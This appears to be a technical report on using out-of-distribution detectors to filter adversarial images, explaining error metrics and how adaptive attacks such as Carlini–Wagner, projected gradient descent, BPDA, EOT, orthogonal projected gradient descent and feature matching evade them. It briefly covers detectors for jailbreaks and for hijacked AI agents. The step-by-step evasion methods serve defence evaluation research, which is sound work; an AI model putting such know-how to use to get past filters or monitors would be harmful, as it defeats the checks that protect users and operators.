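# Out-of-distribution detectors as filters for adversarial inputs, and whether adaptive attacks bypass them

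## What an input filter has to do and how its errors are counted

An input filter runs before or beside a machine-learning classifier and either rejects suspicious inputs or cleans them. Engineers want such filters because an attacker can make a neural network mislabel an image with high confidence by changing it so slightly that it looks the same to a person. Many filters assume that these altered images are unlike the network's training data, so a test for unusual data should also catch them. Researchers had built filters on this assumption by 2016, and other researchers were bypassing them by 2017.

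### Classifiers, inputs and filters

A classifier takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. Most research on filters concerns images, so x is usually a list of pixel values between 0 and 1. A neural network passes x through a chain of layers, and each layer computes a vector of numbers, called activations, from the vector before it. The activation vectors of an inner layer lie in a feature space, and many detectors take their measurements there. The final layer outputs the logits Z(x), one number per class. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which engineers treat as probabilities, and the network returns the class with the largest one.

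An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance, such as "7" for a picture of a 1. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. Adversarial examples also transfer, meaning that one made against one network often fools another, even when the two have different training sets.

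An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the model's training data, whether or not anyone designed it to deceive the model. For example, an ordinary photograph of a shoe is out of distribution for a network that reads handwritten digits. Using an out-of-distribution detector to filter adversarial inputs depends on whether a digit that someone has tampered with is also out of distribution.

There are two kinds of filter. A detector computes a score for each input and rejects the input when the score crosses a threshold. Purification transforms every input to try to remove the adversarial change, then sends the result to the classifier. One very simple version replaces each pixel with the average of the 3×3 block around it. A detector rejects some clean inputs, while purification accepts them all but may alter a few so much that the classifier mislabels them.

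### How large a change counts as small

To quantify "slightly", researchers mostly use distances that Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The L2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. The L∞ (L-infinity) distance is the largest change to any single value, however many values change. The L0 distance is the number of altered pixels.

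L2 and L∞ can give very different measures of the same change to an image. Switching one greyscale pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 under both. But a colour image of 32×32 pixels has 3,072 values, and shifting each by 8/255, a common limit in experiments, gives an L∞ distance of only 0.03 and an L2 distance of about 1.74. The size of a change under one distance is therefore a poor guide to its size under the other, and a filter that works against attacks limited by one may fail against attacks limited by the other. Carlini and Wagner concede that neither distance matches human perception exactly.

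The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to an input, measured by the stated distance. Some attacks have no fixed budget and look for the smallest change that works. For those, researchers report the distortion, which is the distance between the original and adversarial inputs, usually in L2.

This report often refers to two image collections. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28×28 pixels. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images, each 32×32 pixels, of ten kinds of object, such as trucks. MNIST is harder to attack. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner needed a mean L2 distortion of 2.05 to fool an unprotected MNIST network, but only 0.169 to fool a CIFAR-10 one. A filter with good results on MNIST alone has therefore been shown to work only on the dataset that is easier to defend.

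### Why researchers expected adversarial inputs to look unusual

The case for detection starts with geometry. A CIFAR-10 image is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space, where almost every point is visual noise. Many researchers believe that real images lie on a thin, curved surface in this space, called a manifold, with a region (a submanifold) for each class. Earlier work had shown that moving an image along the manifold can change what it depicts. An adversarial change leaves the depicted content intact, since a person still classifies the image correctly. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) therefore concluded that the change must push the image off the manifold.

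Feinman and colleagues illustrated three cases of where an adversarial point might land. In the first, the point has crossed the decision boundary, where the network's label changes, but lies far from any real data of the wrong class. In the second, the wrong class's submanifold has a pocket, and the point sits inside it, close to that class's data and far from the boundary. In the third, the point lies near the boundary and near the submanifolds of both classes. Only the first case is easy to catch by measuring the point's distance from the wrong class's data. Feinman and colleagues said that the pocket presents serious difficulty, and they paired their density estimate with a second score, based on the network's uncertainty, for points that the density estimate misses.

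The inference is flawed because many small moves along the surface, such as slightly thickening a pen stroke, leave the true label unchanged, and the geometry doesn't rule out that the network misreads one of the resulting images. Feinman and colleagues called the off-manifold claim an assumption on which they based their work, and it should still be treated as one.

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) made a more formal argument the same year in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*. They distinguished the real distribution of a class, which covers every input that truly belongs to it, from the distribution a classifier learns from a finite training set. An adversarial digit 3 is still a 3, so it fits the real distribution. But if adversarial 3s also followed the learned distribution, the classifier would label them correctly, and they would not be adversarial. So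 adversarial examples must follow a different distribution from the training data, and a statistical test with enough samples must detect the difference.

The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because it describes a whole population of inputs and a detector has to judge one input at a time. Classifiers also make mistakes on ordinary inputs. The CIFAR-10 network in Carlini and Wagner's detection study labelled 91.5% of images correctly, and the 8.5% it got wrong came from the same source as the rest. As a group, those misclassified images differ in distribution from the training data in the sense the argument uses, yet no single image among them need look strange. A detector needs the difference to be visible in each individual input. Grosse and colleagues knew this, and to detect single adversarial inputs they added an extra output class, which they trained on adversarial examples.

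Unlike natural images, adversarial examples come from a procedure, and the attacker can alter their distribution by changing it. Grosse and colleagues limited their hypothesis to the crafting algorithms that existed at the time, and confirmed it for those with as few as 50 misclassified examples per class. They acknowledge in a footnote that newer attacks based on optimisation defeat the approach, though these attacks need more computation.

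The difference proved fragile under a better attack. Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples without trying to evade any filter, and the batch test that Grosse and colleagues had used could not distinguish 10,000 of these examples on CIFAR-10 from natural images. Feinman and colleagues' density estimate gave the adversarial version of a CIFAR-10 image a higher likelihood than the original 80% of the time. An attacker who does try to evade a filter can search for misclassified inputs that also score like ordinary ones. A detector can withstand that search only if every misclassified input within the attacker's budget scores as unusual, which testing on a sample from one attack cannot establish.

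A filter that can be evaded may still make attacks harder. In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016), Hendrycks and Gimpel argued that an attacker who wants to pass a detector must alter the image more visibly or fail. They tested this on CIFAR-10 by requiring adversarial images to have a typical spread of class probabilities. The mean L2 distance from the original images rose from 0.43 to 1.38, and the search's success rate fell from 100% to 83%. The requirement made the attack harder but did not stop it. Evaluations need to measure, for each filter, how much harder it makes evasion and whether the changes needed to evade it are still invisible.

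### What the attacker knows

A claim that a filter works is incomplete without a description of the attacker. Carlini and Wagner defined three levels of attacker knowledge, and most later work uses the same levels, sometimes under other names.

In an oblivious attack, which Carlini and Wagner call "zero-knowledge", the attacker doesn't know that a filter exists and targets only the classifier. A filter should at least catch these attacks, and one that misses them can be rejected without further testing.

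At the other extreme, the white-box ("perfect-knowledge") attacker has the parameters of both the classifier and the filter. This attacker can compute exactly how each pixel affects the label and the filter's score, and can search for an input that the classifier mislabels and the filter accepts.

The limited-knowledge attacker falls between these two, knowing what kind of filter is in use and how the defender trained it, but not its parameters or the exact training data. This attacker usually trains a substitute filter of the same kind on separate data of similar size and quality, runs a white-box attack on it, and relies on the resulting inputs transferring to the real filter. When the classifier and the detector are separate models, Carlini and Wagner give this attacker the classifier and withhold only the detector, to measure what the detector adds.

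An adaptive attack is designed to fool the classifier and pass the filter at once. White-box attackers mount adaptive attacks directly, and limited-knowledge attackers mount them through substitute models, so hiding the parameters does not by itself rule them out. It does make the attacker distort the input more. Against unprotected MNIST networks, Carlini and Wagner's transferred examples succeeded 98% of the time at a mean L2 distortion of 5.1, compared with 2.05 for a direct attack.

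Limited-knowledge attacks can be tested last, because they are informative only when the filter stops oblivious attacks but fails against white-box ones, which is a common outcome. If an oblivious attack already gets through, the limited-knowledge attacker can reuse it. If even a white-box attack fails, the limited-knowledge attacker, who has less to work with, will fail too.

Carlini and Wagner argued in 2016 that it is both conservative and realistic to assume the attacker knows every parameter, because an attacker who can only query a model can train a substitute on its outputs and attack the substitute.

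### Three standard attacks

The attacks that recur in this literature all use gradients. A network's loss is a number that is large when its answer is wrong. Training the network means computing how a small change to each parameter would alter the loss, then adjusting the parameters to lower it. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and computes how a small change to each *pixel* would alter the loss.

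The fast gradient sign method does this once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). With θ for the network's parameters, y for the true label and L for the loss, the adversarial input is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

The attack changes every pixel value by exactly ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. The rationale is that networks behave almost linearly. In a linear function with weights w, changing each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With thousands of inputs, changes too small to see add up to a large shift. One network in the original experiments misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images with an average confidence of 97.6%, so a filter that only flags low-confidence predictions would miss many of them.

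This method was designed to be fast. It does not search for a small or well-hidden change, and moving every pixel by the full budget leaves a conspicuous trace. Many early detectors had their best results against it.

Projected gradient descent takes many small steps instead of one large one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the step as

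xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) ),

where α is the step size and Π is a projection that returns the point to the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. Under an L∞ budget the projection is easy: clip each pixel value so that it stays within ε of the original. The fast gradient sign method is the special case of a single step of size ε. Because the loss has many separate peaks, attackers usually restart from several random points inside the budget and keep the best result.

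Mądry and colleagues ran projected gradient descent from 100,000 random starts around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than this attack. Adversarial training uses the same attack, training the network on the worst inputs it can find. However, the evidence from the random starts concerned only the loss of a classifier without a filter. Adding a filter's score to the attacker's objective changes the loss surface, and plain projected gradient descent can then stall for reasons unrelated to security.

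The Carlini–Wagner attack has a different goal: the smallest change that yields the chosen wrong label. In its L2 form it searches for the x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(x′), with ℓ(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ).

The first term is the squared distortion. The second compares the logit of the target class t with the highest logit among the other classes. If the highest other logit is 9 and the target's is 4, ℓ is 5, and gradient descent changes the image to close the gap. With κ = 0, the second term stops affecting the search once the two logits are equal. Only the distortion term matters after that, so the search returns an image that the network barely assigns to the wrong class. With κ = 10, the second term keeps affecting the search until the target leads by 10. κ therefore sets how confidently the network misclassifies the image. Attackers raise it when an example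 must still work under other conditions, such as after a blur or on another model, but this increases the distortion.

The constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms. If it is too small, the distortion term dominates and x′ stays so close to x that the label never changes. If it is too large, the label changes but the image moves further than it had to. The attack finds a good value by binary search. The formula uses logits because probabilities vary over several orders of magnitude during the search, so no single c would suit all of it, whereas logits vary far less. An attacker who adds a filter's score to the objective has to consider its scale for the same reason.

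Carlini and Wagner built this attack to test defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their new attacks succeeded on 100% of images, which showed that the 0.5% was due to the weakness of the earlier attacks. A filter tested only on existing attacks can look strong for the same reason.

The two stronger attacks also produce different kinds of result. For projected gradient descent, the result is a success rate within a fixed limit on distortion. The Carlini–Wagner attack usually succeeds on nearly every image, so its result is the mean distortion it needs, and a filter helps to the extent that it raises that mean.

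### Counting a filter's errors

A detector can err by accepting an adversarial example or by rejecting a clean input. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial examples it rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it rejects. Moving the threshold to improve one rate worsens the other, so neither is informative alone. A detector that rejects everything, for example, has a true positive rate of 100%. Accuracy alone doesn't show this tradeoff, so Carlini and Wagner asked researchers to report both rates, or at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

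The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it, called AUROC or AUC, summarizes the detector's performance in one number without requiring a choice of threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel interpret it as the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean input. Random guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%. A value below 50% means that the detector tends to score adversarial inputs as more normal than clean ones.

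For security, the attacker's joint success rate matters more. This is the share of attacked inputs that both fool the classifier and get past the detector. Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 images, the classifier mislabels 900 of them, and the detector rejects 600 of those 900. The joint success rate is 300 out of 1,000, or 30%. Some papers divide by only the 900 mislabeled images, which gives 33%, and call the result a bypass rate. The difference between the two figures grows when the attack often fails to fool the classifier, so readers comparing papers should check the denominator.

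The strictest measure is robust accuracy with detection. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022), Tramèr gives the formal version, as an error rate, on which his proof about the difficulty of detection rests. An input x with true label y counts as a success only if

f(x) = y, and f(x̂) is either y or "reject" for every x̂ within distance ε of x,

where f is the classifier and detector taken as one system. The clean input must pass and get the right label, so a detector that rejects everything scores zero. And the condition covers *every* permitted perturbation, whether or not anyone has found it. Experiments cannot check that. An attack can only supply counterexamples, so a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound that a better attack may lower, and only a mathematical proof can supply a lower bound. For purification, which never rejects, the condition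 is simply that the whole system labels every permitted perturbation correctly.

Papers do not always use "robust accuracy" in this sense. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes a detector for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Without the detector, projected gradient descent fools the classifier every time. With the detector running at a 5% false positive rate, the system's clean accuracy falls from 92.49% to 88.70%, and its robust accuracy under the same attack is 99.27%. Under Tramèr's definition, robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because any input that the system gets wrong without an attack also counts as an error under attack. The 99.27% must therefore come from a more lenient measure, and it applies only to the attack that the evaluators ran.

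### What a high AUROC leaves open

When AUROC is interpreted in terms of a random adversarial example, that example comes from the attack the evaluator chose. Attackers choose their own attacks rather than sampling at random from the evaluator's, and changing the attack can move the AUROC from one end of the scale to the other.

Switching from one oblivious attack to another can be enough to make a detector perform worse. Hendrycks and Gimpel's main detector had an AUROC of 100% against fast gradient sign images on CIFAR-10 and 92.8% against images from an iterative attack. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt a detector that uses a network's inner layers and confirmed that it caught 99% of examples from each of two simple attacks, one of which was fast gradient sign. When they trained and tested it on their own stronger attack, the best version they could produce caught 81% of the adversarial examples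 and rejected 28% of clean images.

An attack aimed at the out-of-distribution score itself can make adversarial images look more normal to the detector than normal ones. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, attacked several common scores on CIFAR-10 this way, and three of them fell to AUCs under 3%, where random guessing would give 50%.

AUROC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. A filter in service runs at one threshold, where it rejects few clean inputs, and that corner of the curve can be poor while the total area looks respectable. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's own detector, a second network that they trained against adaptive attacks, kept an AUC of 79.1% on CIFAR-10 under direct attack. At a 5% false positive rate it caught 38.8% of the successful attacks, and at 1% it caught 21.5%. With the thresholds they set for actual use, 57.2% got past. (That is a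 bypass rate in the sense above; since the targeted attacks succeeded at least 96.4% of the time, the joint success rate would be only slightly lower.)

The same thing happens outside image classification. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) examines detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model do what its developers trained it to refuse. On one model, the detector caught between 0% and 100% of one family of attacks at its working threshold, depending on which examples the evaluators happened to draw as reference data, while the overall AUROC barely changed.

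### Rare attacks and false alarms

Test sets often contain about as many adversarial inputs as clean ones, which is rarely true of real traffic. This mismatch has worse effects than most people expect.

Suppose a service receives a million inputs a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is adversarial (100 attacks and 999,900 clean inputs), and its detector catches 95% of the attacks.

| False positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real attacks |
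|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 49,995 | 0.19% |
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | about 49% |

At a 5% false positive rate, a person reviewing the alarms sees more than 500 legitimate inputs for each attack. At 1%, they still see about 105. Attacks make up half of the alarms only when the detector rejects roughly one legitimate input in 10,000. If the service refuses every flagged input without review, then at 5% it turns away almost 50,000 legitimate requests a day to stop 95 attacks.

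The general rule gives the precision, the share of alarms that are real. With π for the share of inputs that are adversarial, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate,

precision = π·TPR / ( π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR ).

When π is tiny, precision depends almost entirely on the false positive rate. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) measured this effect on detectors that read AI agents' logs for signs that an attacker has taken control. One detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of only 0.076, or about twelve false alarms for each true one, even though attacks made up 2% of sessions, a far higher share than in the example above. Precision also varied with the kind of clean traffic, from 0.117 against plainly benign sessions to 0.039 against harmless sessions that resembled attacks. A false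 positive rate measured on a tidy test set may therefore not hold on messier real inputs.

The table is also optimistic because it holds the catch rate at 95% on every row. A stricter threshold lets more attacks through. In Vashagh and Razavi-Far's experiment, it lowered the catch rate from 38.8% to 21.5%. The 95% figure also applies to only one particular attack. Abbasi and colleagues did not test attackers who adapted to the detectors, and only one of the eleven earlier evaluations they audited had tested such attackers. If adaptation reduces the 95 catches to zero, the operator still has to handle 49,995 false alarms that day.

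## How to build an attack that knows the filter is there

An adaptive attack has to come after the defender has completely specified the defence, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner explain in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). If the defender changes the filter after an evaluation, the evaluator has to attack the new version with knowledge of the change. For a detector, the work goes in this order:

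1. Run a strong oblivious attack against the classifier alone, and count how many of the resulting images the detector rejects.
2. Write one differentiable function that is low only when the classifier gives the wrong label and the detector accepts the input.
3. Minimise that function by gradient descent, either within a fixed perturbation budget or with distortion as a cost.
4. If the attack fails, find out why before crediting the detector.

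Detectors that are themselves neural networks make a good first case, because they have usable gradients and the procedure runs almost without trouble.

### Three detectors built from neural networks

To add their extra output class, Grosse and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on N classes, generated adversarial examples against it, labelled these N+1, and trained a new network on the combined data. The system rejects any input that the new network puts in class N+1. Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, left the classifier unchanged and trained a separate binary network to tell clean images from adversarial ones. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, also trained a binary detector, but attached it to the classifier's inner layers, so its inputs are activations rather than pixels.

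Early results were encouraging. Grosse and colleagues' extra class caught more than 80% of adversarial examples on two of three datasets, and on the third the attacker needed a 150% larger perturbation. Metzen and colleagues found that a detector trained on one attack also caught similar and weaker attacks.

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt all three detectors and first tested them with the oblivious form of their own attack. On MNIST, after training on examples from that attack, the extra class caught 98.5% of new ones and Gong's detector caught 98%. On CIFAR-10, both caught only 70% of the attacks while rejecting 40% of clean images, though neither group had claimed that its method worked there. Metzen's detector, designed for CIFAR-10, had the high false positive rate described earlier. The oblivious attack was enough to judge the detectors on CIFAR-10, but those that passed on MNIST still had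 to be tested with an adaptive attack.

### One function for both goals

When the detector is an extra "reject" class, the classifier and detector are a single network with N+1 outputs, so Carlini and Wagner ran their standard attack on it with an ordinary class as the target. The attack succeeds when the target's logit exceeds the reject logit and those of the other classes, because the network then gives the wrong label and accepts the image.

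When the detector is a separate network, the attacker can combine the two into a single artificial classifier. Let Z_F(x) be the classifier's logits and Z_D(x) the detector's single logit, which is positive when the detector would reject x. Carlini and Wagner define a function G with N+1 outputs:

G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for i ≤ N,

G(x)_{N+1} = (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ.

Suppose the classifier's highest logit is 8. If the detector's logit is 0.5, the last output is 1.5 × 8 = 12, which is higher than the logit of any ordinary class, so G assigns the image to "reject". If the detector's logit is −0.25, the last output is 0.75 × 8 = 6, so G assigns the image to the classifier's top class. The attacker can put G into the Carlini–Wagner attack in place of Z and search for the smallest change that makes G output the target class.

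The construction requires the classifier's highest logit to be positive. If it were −2 and the detector's logit 0.5, the last output would be −3, and G would count the image as accepted even though the real detector rejects it. An attacker can avoid this by adding the same large constant to all the classifier's logits, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

Like the original attack, G uses logits because no single constant c suits a loss whose gradient varies by several orders of magnitude, as the gradient of a detector's output probability does. At a logit of 10, the probability of "adversarial" is 0.99995, and a small change in the logit moves that probability about 5,500 times less than the same change would at a logit of 0. An attack that used the probability would get almost no guidance on the images that the detector rejects most confidently. Carlini and Wagner designed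 G to be mostly linear so that its gradient stays fairly steady.

With full knowledge of the parameters, these attacks defeated all three detectors:

| Detector | Dataset | Mean L2 distortion without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra output class (Grosse) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate binary network (Gong) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network on inner layers (Metzen) | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |

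Both MNIST attacks succeeded on every image. An informed attacker needed only 10% to 13% more distortion to evade the detectors that had caught 98% of oblivious attacks. On CIFAR-10, the same two detection methods raised the distortion by less than 5%. Metzen's detector raised it by 34%, the largest relative increase of the three, but the baseline distortion was so small that the altered images still looked identical to the originals. Carlini and Wagner judged detectors that rely on a second network or extra layers to be the least effective of the ten methods they studied. A network that processes images has adversarial examples of its own, and an attacker with access to its gradients can find them.

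Metzen and colleagues had already proposed an attack that fools the classifier and the detector together, and a way to train the detector to counteract it. Carlini and Wagner trained their copy of the detector as they had trained Gong's, so their result applies to the basic version, without this training. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) treats the same idea as a minimax game, in which an attacker changes images to raise the loss and the defender adjusts the detector's parameters to lower it. Such training depends on a good attack, because a detector trained against a weak attack learns to stop only that attack.

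### Failed attacks against weak detectors

An adaptive attack can fail because no evasive image exists within the budget or because the search did not find one. Only the first would count in the detector's favor, and you can't tell from success rates alone which one happened.

Badly scaled losses are a common cause of failed searches. The same construction as G failed at first against a detector based on dropout, whose score comes from probabilities rather than logits. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found a similar failure in an attack written by a detector's designers. The designers' version of projected gradient descent left out the sign operation, so each step's length depended on the gradient's. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient's length can be 1 when the classifier is undecided but 0.00001 or less when it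 is confident, so the attack barely moved against confident predictions. Tramèr and colleagues suspected a fault because switching to a loss based on logits raised the attack's success from 8.5% to over 32%, although the two losses normally give results within a few percentage points of each other.

The weight between the two goals causes trouble even when the scales are sensible. The usual objective for attacking a detector is

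minimise L(x′) + λ·g(x′), with x′ within distance ε of x,

where L is low when the classifier gives the target label, g is the detector's score, and λ sets how much the score matters. With λ too small, the search finds misclassified images that the detector rejects. With λ too large, it finds images that look perfectly normal to the detector and that the classifier still labels correctly. The crude remedy is to repeat the attack with a range of weights, such as 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, and to count an image as broken if any run succeeds on it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends this kind of counting for any set of attacks: take the best attack on each image, then average over images. If two weights each succeed on half the images and the halves do not overlap, the attacker wins every time, although each run alone would suggest 50%.

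A search may also stop too early. For one defence that combined several networks, the designers reported 48% accuracy after ten-step attacks. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, accuracy fell to 26%. It fell further to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% with three repetitions per image. A different attack, which starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and moves back towards the original, succeeded on the remaining images.

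Several signs can show that an attack's search is failing, even if the cause is unknown. One is that an attack with no limit on distortion sometimes fails. Such an attack should always succeed eventually, because it can replace the input with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues distrusted an evaluation of a detector for speech recordings for this reason. Their own attack succeeded every time, with a median L∞ distortion of 46 on a scale of 65,536 values, compared with 41 without the detector. An adaptive attack that does no better than an oblivious one is also suspicious, as is a one-step attack that beats a many-step one. If an attack that uses only the model's outputs beats one that uses its gradients, the gradients are probably unusable.

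### When the gradients are missing or random

Some filters contain a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding pixel values. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the derivative is zero and gradient descent has no direction to follow. The input can still be easy to attack, because larger changes do alter the rounded value.

The standard remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real filter to compute the output, but computes the gradient with a smooth, similar function in place of any step that has no useful gradient. For rounding, or for a filter that removes noise and returns nearly the same image, the identity function is often enough, so the gradient is computed as if the step did nothing. The approximation fails if the substitute is a poor match. Tramèr and colleagues warn against using BPDA for arbitrary functions,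 since the step must already be almost differentiable.

It is sometimes simpler to remove the operations that interfere with an attack. One defence passed its networks' outputs through a sigmoid, then a logarithm, then a softmax, and the attack's loss took another logarithm. This chain was numerically unstable, which ruined the gradients. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary operations and changed the loss, which lowered accuracy from the reported 57% to below 20%. Repeating the attack with each wrong class as the target then lowered it to under 5%.

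Random filters need different treatment. If a filter adds fresh noise to every input, the gradient from one run points partly in a direction that only helps against that particular noise. Expectation over Transformation, or EOT, averages the gradient over many random draws:

∇ₓ E[f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇ₓ f_{rᵢ}(x),

where r stands for the filter's random choices and n is the number of draws. The average keeps the directions that help across most draws. It has to happen at each step of the attack: running n complete attacks on unstable gradients and averaging their results mostly averages failures.

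Tramèr and colleagues needed both remedies to attack ME-Net, a filter that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. BPDA alone reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 35%, and also averaging each gradient over 40 random deletions reduced it to 15%. A version of ME-Net with adversarial training fell from 50% to 32%, which is worse than the 40% or more that adversarial training gives without the filter, probably because the designers had trained it against the weaker attack.

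A network can have erratic gradients without any randomness. In one design, each layer kept only its largest activations and set the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image could change which activations were kept. This broke the loss into many small pieces, and the gradient at any point described only the piece containing that point. Tramèr and colleagues recovered the overall slope by averaging gradients at 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image. Accuracy for the adversarially trained version fell from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%.

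According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, relied on obfuscated gradients, and circumvented all seven.

### Orthogonal projected gradient descent

Even with good gradients, an attack that optimizes the sum of two losses can use its perturbation budget badly. It may satisfy one goal by a wide margin and still fail the other, a problem that Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) call perturbation waste in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. For example, the search may push the detector's score far below the threshold while the classifier still gives the correct label. Lowering λ might help, but the right value can differ between images, and even between the start and end of a search on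 one image.

Their first remedy, selective gradient descent, drops λ. At each step, the attacker checks whether the classifier already gives the target label. If it does not, the step follows only the classifier's gradient. If it does, the step follows only the detector's gradient, so the attack doesn't try to make the classifier more confident than necessary.

Selective steps can undo each other when the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions. Orthogonal projected gradient descent therefore removes from each step the part that would affect the other goal. Write a for the classifier's gradient and b for the detector's, with signs chosen so that moving along either one helps the attacker. While the classifier still has to be fooled, the step is

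a − (a·b / ‖b‖²) · b,

which is at right angles to b. Once the classifier gives the target label, a and b swap places. Under either rule, the attacker still projects the result back into the perturbation budget.

Take a = (1, 0) and b = (−0.8, 0.6), two gradients of length 1 that largely conflict. A unit step along a gains 1 on the classifier and loses 0.8 on the detector. The sum of the gradients is (0.2, 0.6), and a unit step in that direction gains 0.32 on each. The orthogonal step starts from (1, 0) + 0.8 · (−0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, 0.48), which becomes (0.6, 0.8) at unit length. It gains 0.60 on the classifier and changes the detector's score by −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, to first order. ("To first order" means that the calculation treats both functions as straight near the current image. Over a longer step they curve, and the score may drift.)

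If the image already passes the detector, the orthogonal step makes nearly twice the progress on the remaining goal, because it doesn't also work toward the one already met. This advantage disappears if the image fails both goals equally, since alternating between the two orthogonal directions in this example moves the image along exactly the same line as the sum does.

Implementers should follow the attack's description rather than its printed formula. Read in the usual notation, the formula in Bryniarski and colleagues' paper subtracts the projection of b onto a, which leaves a multiple of a. In this example the result is (1.8, 0), which is just a longer version of the classifier gradient. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* prints the same form. The accompanying text in both papers makes clear that the step should be orthogonal to the other gradient.

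Bryniarski and colleagues tried the method on four detectors that nobody had yet broken:

- The honeypot defence plants patterns in the classifier during training that make certain perturbations very easy to find, then rejects images whose activations resemble the signature of a planted pattern.
- Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network on the activations of the classifier's dense layers, much as Metzen's detector does with other inner layers.
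- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier's output with that of a second classifier whose input has passed through a wavelet transform, and rejects images on which the two disagree.
- The steganalysis detector borrows methods for finding messages hidden in pictures. It measures how the differences between neighbouring pixels depend on one another.

They measured the joint success rate of targeted attacks at a stated false positive rate. For each case, the table gives the better result from the selective and orthogonal attacks, with L∞ budgets.

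| Detector | Attack success reported earlier | ε = 0.01, 5% false positives | ε = 0.031, 5% false positives | ε = 0.031, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 100% | 86.5% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 93.1% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 98.8% | 100% | 62% |

The last column is the most damaging because it shows that even a defender who rejected half of all clean images would stop only a minority of the attacks. An error in rebuilding a defence can make it look weaker than it is, but the designers of the honeypot and Dense Layer Analysis defences confirmed that the adversarial images evaded their detectors.

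The steganalysis result is less direct because Bryniarski and colleagues did not attack the original detector. Its features come from counting discrete pixel differences, which has no gradient, so they wrote a differentiable version of the count. They also replaced its ensemble of classifiers with a small neural network. They showed that the pixel statistics are a poor basis for detection. This was also the only one of the four cases in which they had trouble pushing the score below that of the clean image, so the AUC was almost exactly 0.5.

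Neither version of the attack is always better. Against Dense Layer Analysis at the smaller budget, the selective attack succeeded 83% of the time and the orthogonal attack 37.4%. An evaluator who ran only the orthogonal attack would have greatly overstated that detector's strength. Bryniarski and colleagues advise against applying the method blindly, since a future defence may fail in a way that calls for a different attack.

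### Copying a natural image

Another approach avoids weighing the goals against each other. The attacker picks an ordinary image of the target class and changes the input until its activations at some inner layer match those of the ordinary image. If the match is close, everything the network computes after that layer also matches: the classifier outputs the target label, and any detector that reads those activations sees the values of a natural image. Tramèr and colleagues call this a feature adversary. The objective has one term,

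minimise ‖h(x′) − h(x_t)‖²,

where h(x) is the chosen layer's activation vector and x_t is the natural image. The attacker doesn't need the detector's gradient, or even its parameters, provided the detector reads only what the attacker has matched.

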